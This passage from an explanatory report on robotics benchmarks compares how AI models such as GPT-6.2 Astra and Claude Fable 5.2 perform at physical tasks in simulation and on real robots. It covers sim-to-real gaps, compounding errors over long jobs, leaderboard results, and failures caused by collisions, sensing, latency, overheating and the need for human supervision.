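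In one condition, the models moved two free-floating grippers and a camera. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the other, the models had to do the same jobs with a simulated two-armed robot on wheels, and none of the nine models completed any. Each model had only one attempt per job in each condition, but if Fable's five successes had been randomly distributed among its 32 attempts across both conditions, there would have been only about a 2% chance of all five being with the floating grippers.

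A simulator that models a floating gripper without an arm will produce scores that no physical robot could match, however accurate the simulator's physics. The floating gripper can approach a cup from any direction, but a physical robot has to stand where its arm can reach the cup without its elbow hitting the coffee machine next to it.

The length of the jobs also lowered the scores. Opus completed 39 of 80 separate parts when each part began from a correct state that the developers had prepared. In a complete job, each part begins from whatever the model has left behind, such as a badly pressed dose of coffee or a cup that isn't straight.

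### Paired tests and positive results

Robots' Last Exam also includes the kind of paired test needed to measure the gap between simulation and reality. It uses three tasks with different physics: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a bin bag. The scene size, cameras, gripper and commands matched between the simulator and a physical robot with two arms. GPT-6 Astra wrote a control program for the robot and debugged it in simulation. The program then ran unchanged in both settings, with the same rules for success.

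On the physical robot, the programs succeeded in 85.6% of trials, and each task's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This is direct evidence that a policy tuned only in simulation can work on hardware, even with liquids and soft materials. The developers chose the tasks and tested their own simulator, so success rates may drop more on other tasks. The robot also didn't have to find its way around a shop.

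A gap of this size matters more in longer jobs, because errors build up. If a job has ten independent steps and the policy can't recover from errors, a 95% chance of success per step in simulation gives a 60% chance of finishing, while an 85.6% chance per step on the robot gives 21%. The gap would grow from about 9 points per step to 39 points for the whole job.

Tests of specialised policies on a larger scale are now available too. In November 2026, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published separate leaderboards for reasoning, simulated control and physical control, along with one for video-generating models. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026), a report from the launch event, gives these results:

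| Leaderboard | Models | Test | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied reasoning | 30 | 13,262 questions from 27 public benchmarks | Gemini 4 Argon | 75 |
| Control in simulation | 10 | 98 tasks, 42,000 rollouts | π0.5 | 59.83 |
| Control of physical robots | 10 | 50 tasks, 5,000 rollouts | InternVLA-A1.5 | 66.56 |

The two leaderboards have different leaders, so first place in simulation did not guarantee first place on the robots. The physical leader's score is higher than the simulation leader's, which would make no sense if the physical leaderboard were just a harder version of the same test. The leaderboards use different numbers of tasks, and the totals don't show how any one policy did on the same task in simulation and on a robot. The Academy's main contribution to this question is its number of physical trials. If it divided them evenly, each policy had 500, and the standard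 error of a success rate near 67% would be about two percentage points. With that many trials, running the same tasks in simulation and on robots could measure the gap between the two for ten policies at once.

### Where successes are lost, and what simulators could add

Physical trials end most abruptly when the arm hits something. In a simulator, a robot that misses the socket with a plug can try again. On one of the physical arms, the first missed insertion usually hit the socket hard enough to trigger a protective stop. On another, two of the three trials ended in a collision fault. Thin cloth caused similar trouble because the gripper easily touched the table underneath. Astra never recovered from such a fault, so a longer time limit would not have helped.

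A simulator could easily end the rollout when a force exceeds the physical robot's limit. Simulating contact accurately enough is harder, because whether a plug slides in depends on friction and tiny alignment errors. A simulator should also reproduce the difference between the movements a policy requests and those the robot makes. In one successful trial on the humanoid, none of the 26 arm movements reached its commanded position (18 stalled and 8 ran out of time), but Astra still picked up the toy by adjusting as it went.

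Sensing problems also caused losses. Depth errors from mirrors and screens stopped the modular policy in real homes, and Gervet and colleagues recommend that simulators include realistic depth noise. Camera positions are even easier to reproduce in a simulator, and they can determine whether a trial succeeds. When a single arm tried to put a flower in a vase, the opening was out of view of its wrist camera, and the flower fell beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower. There was only one attempt on each robot, but the two-arm trial shows active perception in a physical task. Policies that imitate people have little chance to learn this move, because a human operator usually watches the scene directly and has no reason to reposition the robot's camera.

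Delay can cause physical robots to fail, but most simulated benchmarks exclude it by design. On the humanoid, calls to Astra took a median of about 25 seconds each and made up roughly 90% of the time in every run. A simulator can include this delay by keeping its clock running while it waits for the model's response. The SenseTime study tried this in a simulated apartment, where Astra had to make breakfast with no demonstrations. Astra monitored an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, but the burner was not off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred.

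A check of the final state would have missed some lapses in the same apartment. Astra opened the fridge to put away the milk, then carried fruit to the table, leaving the door open for almost eight minutes before it was closed. These are single episodes, so they don't give a failure rate. Keeping the clock running while the model responds also makes a benchmark harder to repeat, because the score then depends on how busy the model's servers are. According to the study, at least one benchmark, Vals Robobench, already keeps its physics running during this delay.

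Astra got its best simulated scores by continuing to try, but computing limits how long it can do this, and on a physical robot so do wear and heat. The computing needed is the same in simulation and on a robot, and it is easy to report. Fable's runs in Robots' Last Exam averaged about five hours and 54 million input tokens per job. Heat ended both attempts to collect four flowers in a basket. The robot's torso overheated with no flowers in the basket in one run and one flower in the other. On another robot, finger joints stalled under load until the hand reached 62°C, a limit Astra had set for itself. A simulator could model motor temperature, but someone would have to measure how quickly a particular robot heats up.

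Supervision is the hardest part of running a physical robot to simulate, because it consists of what people do around the robot. Some of it raises the success rate. A pair of robot hands failed to pick up a toy in three one-hour trials with grasping code that Astra wrote, but succeeded in all three trials when Astra used grasping scripts written by a person, the fastest in nine minutes. A benchmark can report how much help people gave alongside the score, but it can't remove the need for that help. On one of the arms that folded cloth, an operator had to approve every movement before the robot made it, and the one successful attempt at the dark-blue cloth took 196 minutes.
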